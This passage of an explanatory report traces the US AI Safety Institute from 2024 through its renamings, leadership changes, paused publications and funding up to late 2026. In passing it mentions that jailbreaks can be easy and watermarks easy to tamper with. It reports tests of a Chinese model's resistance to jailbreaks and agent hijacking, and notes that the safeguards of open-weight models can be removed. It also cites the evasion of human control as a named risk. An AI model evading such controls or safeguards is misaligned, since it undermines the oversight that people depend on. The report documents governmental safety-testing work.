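Kelly told CSIS that the work was hard for three reasons: AI was developing quickly, even developers could not explain some of what their models did, and companies, researchers and governments all had to coordinate. She did not think safety meant slowing down, because people would use AI more if they trusted it, and wider use would lead to more innovation. She also thought companies had their own reasons to avoid accidents, but that government had to be involved because it had expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that companies lacked.

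By December, Kelly was franker about how little anyone could recommend. At a Reuters conference in New York on 10 December, she said it was hard to tell developers which safeguards to adopt when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024, *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux*). She said that jailbreaks could be easy, and that watermarks on AI-generated images were too easy to tamper with for officials to devise guidance on them.

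Her remarks are consistent with the Sonnet results. They also help explain why the misuse guidelines were still a draft, though a second round of comments takes time regardless of the state of the science. They are harder to reconcile with the content report the institute had released three weeks earlier, which NIST presented as guidance. The report described voluntary approaches to the problem, but Kelly evidently did not think the watermarking methods were good enough to recommend with confidence.

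### Small budget, no statute

A small budget also limited the US institute. Kelly's CSIS interviewer put the UK institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and said it had already hired dozens of technical staff. Congress had given Kelly at most $10 million. The difference in resources may have affected the tests. The British had 32 privately developed hacking challenges, while the Americans relied on public benchmarks for hacking, biology and machine learning. Public questions may be in a model's training data, which can raise its score without making it more capable.

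The institute made up part of the shortfall with outside software and experts. It ran its agents on Inspect, testing software that the UK institute had made freely available, and experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped with the o1 test. In November 2024 the administration made this cooperation more formal by creating a task force, led by the institute, that also included the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Experts from other agencies could fill gaps in the institute's knowledge, but those agencies decided how long to lend them.

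On 31 July 2024, the day of Kelly's CSIS interview, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law. In September the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar center at NIST under another name. Neither bill reached a vote in its full chamber, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

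The bills had enough support from both parties to get through committee, but they did not get time on the floor. The two chambers would also have had to reconcile their different versions. The election probably made passage harder, because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and Republicans had little reason to write a Biden-era institute into law weeks before he took office. Dastin and colleagues reported that in December Kelly was still answering questions about the institute's future under Trump by calling AI safety bipartisan.

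## How the institute was renamed and its leadership replaced

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived because its existence did not depend on the order, but it lost the tasks that Kelly had called its first priority. Kelly left on 5 February. Insurance Journal reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear at the time. In a LinkedIn post announcing her departure, Kelly said she was confident that the institute's future was "bright".

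Kelly later joined Anthropic, one of the two developers whose models the institute had tested while she ran it. Tabassi moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Christiano, whose appointment had caused the main controversy of 2024, stayed for at least 17 months after Kelly left. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names him as head of AI safety and ranks the technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

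### Two new names and a narrower mandate

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This misdescribed the institute, which had never regulated anyone and whose guidance companies were free to ignore. The tasks Lutnick listed for the center departed less from the institute's work than his language suggested.

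| Subject | Institute, 2023–24 | Center, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Testing | Evaluate models and red-team them for dangerous capabilities | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
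| Guidance | Technical guidance, including for regulators, on subjects from watermarking to discrimination | Security practices, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Rival countries' AI | Not a stated priority | Look for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' systems; assess the international competition |
| Work abroad | Agree on common tests with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

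Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, the tests and the cooperation with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. He dropped the advice to regulators and any mention of discrimination or watermarks, and he added the work on foreign systems. He also made the center the government's main point of contact with industry for testing.

The second renaming changed almost nothing but the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's web page as of late November 2026, repeats the six tasks of June 2025 nearly word for word. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" and a reference to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Researchers usually use the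 word to mean systems that surpass humans, but NIST has not limited the center to such systems.

The new name came into use around the end of September. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the term in its title by 30 September 2026, when the page was edited. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump then announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

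Opinions differed more on the 2025 change. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him crediting support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson took the focus on security flaws and model evaluations as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security went together, much as Kelly had argued.

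The other reading is that the government turned away from safety, and dropping the word from the institute's name is not the only evidence for it. Harris had wanted the institute to deal with everyday harms as well, and Lutnick left those out. Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a danger. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks do not include it, though he introduced them with "such as", so the list may not be complete. In a NIST (2026) presentation from March, the center listed five focus areas, the first of which was helping AI to spread through the US economy. Three others were encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the remaining one, secure deployment, clearly covers dangers from American models.

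Carson's reading fits the testers' daily work better than it fits the center's purpose. Kelly's staff had also mostly tested for cyber and biological risks, so they could carry on much as before. But officials had created the institute partly to inform future rules, and the center has instructions to resist such rules when other governments write them.

### Testing under the new name

The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026, adding to those Kelly had reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. The center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots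 toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section on these agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. But two people familiar with the center's work told the outlet in July that the testing was continuing as before.

The task force of national security agencies that Kelly's institute set up in November 2024 had added members by May 2026, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies adopt it. NIST also lists a research partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

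Much of the center's published work in 2026 dealt with Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 in July. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On those comparisons, Z.ai was about six months behind the American developers overall and four months behind in hacking.

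The testers combined many tasks into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about ten times in eleven if it gained 400 points. The scale allows comparisons over time, which the separate scores in the institute's 2024 reports did not. The result still depends on which tasks the center chose.

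GLM-5.2 also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent. But NIST cautioned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

Transformer noted that when OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety testing of their mid-2026 models, they listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the center. The center may have found flaws that the companies did not credit or publish, but their accounts are one of the few public measures of what the center's access to American models achieved.

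### Burns, Fall and Raman

The center had two directors and an acting director within four months in 2026. The administration chose the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, and the White House removed him within days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, officials had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

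Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Transformer reported that he was removed four days into his tenure, and the Associated Press reported that the director was hired and fired within days. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, wrote only that the administration had "initially picked" him, which could also describe someone still being onboarded. Either way, he had no time to change anything. Unlike Kelly, Burns had experience in frontier AI research, but he had gained it at a company the White House distrusted.

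Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him in late April. Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to name a successor in the coming weeks, Quartz (2026) reported.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the center. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier. The department told Axios that he would "continue to oversee" the center, as any NIST director would. In practice, he now led both the center and an agency with a $1.85 billion budget. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader, although a successor had been promised.

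### What the center stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary, the sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center could keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. The pause was to last while officials carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier.

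That order invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release. It also assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Lutnick had limited the center to leading unclassified evaluations, so the most sensitive cyber testing went to other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed Trump was assigning a new group to do work the center already did.

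The government had some reason for secrecy. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's strengths and broken safeguards could help an attacker choose which model to use. But the government could have withheld only the dangerous details. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the UK institute kept its biology results private and published its other findings.

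In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and proposed that the agency and the center work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and sent Lutnick only a copy.

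The pause was not complete. The center released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, three weeks after Budd wrote and more than five weeks after the reported order. The officials may have exempted Chinese models or agreed to this one report. In late November the center's web page still featured GLM-5.2 under its news and updates. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

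The Associated Press went further in November and reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That was too broad by early December, at least, when NIST was listing new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents while developers train and test AI systems. The center had also opened a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, for public comment until 22 February 2027. The draft continues the discussion of marginal risk in the institute's misuse guidelines.

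The center was still publishing advice on how to test AI, but its findings on particular American models stayed private, so outsiders could not check how it applied its methods to the models most Americans use. The administration finalised its own testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

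### Supervision from the White House

The White House was involved in running the center well before the autumn. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him in about April 2026, the month Burns was removed. In October the site reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

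In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither describes a legal transfer of the whole center, which remained part of NIST.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. Events earlier in the year support this. When the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center appears to have tested the model in question days beforehand, and someone briefed Fall on its abilities, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White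 House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. If the testers worked for the White House, they might at least get their results to officials like these in time.

Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The prominence is more plausible than the money, because Congress sets the center's appropriation.

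Critics feared that officials might change or hide findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The fear has a specific basis, since Cairncross was reportedly among those who halted the public reports. If he also supervises the testers, the public has few ways to learn whether he has overruled them. Rumman Chowdhury welcomed NIST as the institute's home in 2024 because its staff were career employees. Those employees can still do careful work, but closer ties to the president's advisers weaken the protection she valued.

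It was also unclear whether the center would have only one set of supervisors. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" and asked him to coordinate AI policy across the government.

### The same $10 million

Congress allotted the center "up to $10,000,000" for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. As in 2024, this was a ceiling, although news reports usually give the center's budget as $10 million a year. The money came out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The amount appears in a statement accompanying the spending act, which gives the statement the same standing as the explanation that normally comes with a negotiated bill (Congressional Record, 2026).

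Transformer puts the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. The difference is half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that this investment in NIST's AI testing began in July 2024, when Kelly was still director and before Trump returned to office. NIST had committed about $6.2 million of the loan.

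The UK institute had far more money and staff. The Associated Press reported that the center's $10 million was about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, counting the loan, reported that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

In late June 2026 the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed the committee to authorise. A draft of a larger bill proposed $100 million. The smaller bill would also write the center's duties into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reported that some legislators had discussed moving the center to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's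 job of promoting economic growth could conflict with the center's safety work.
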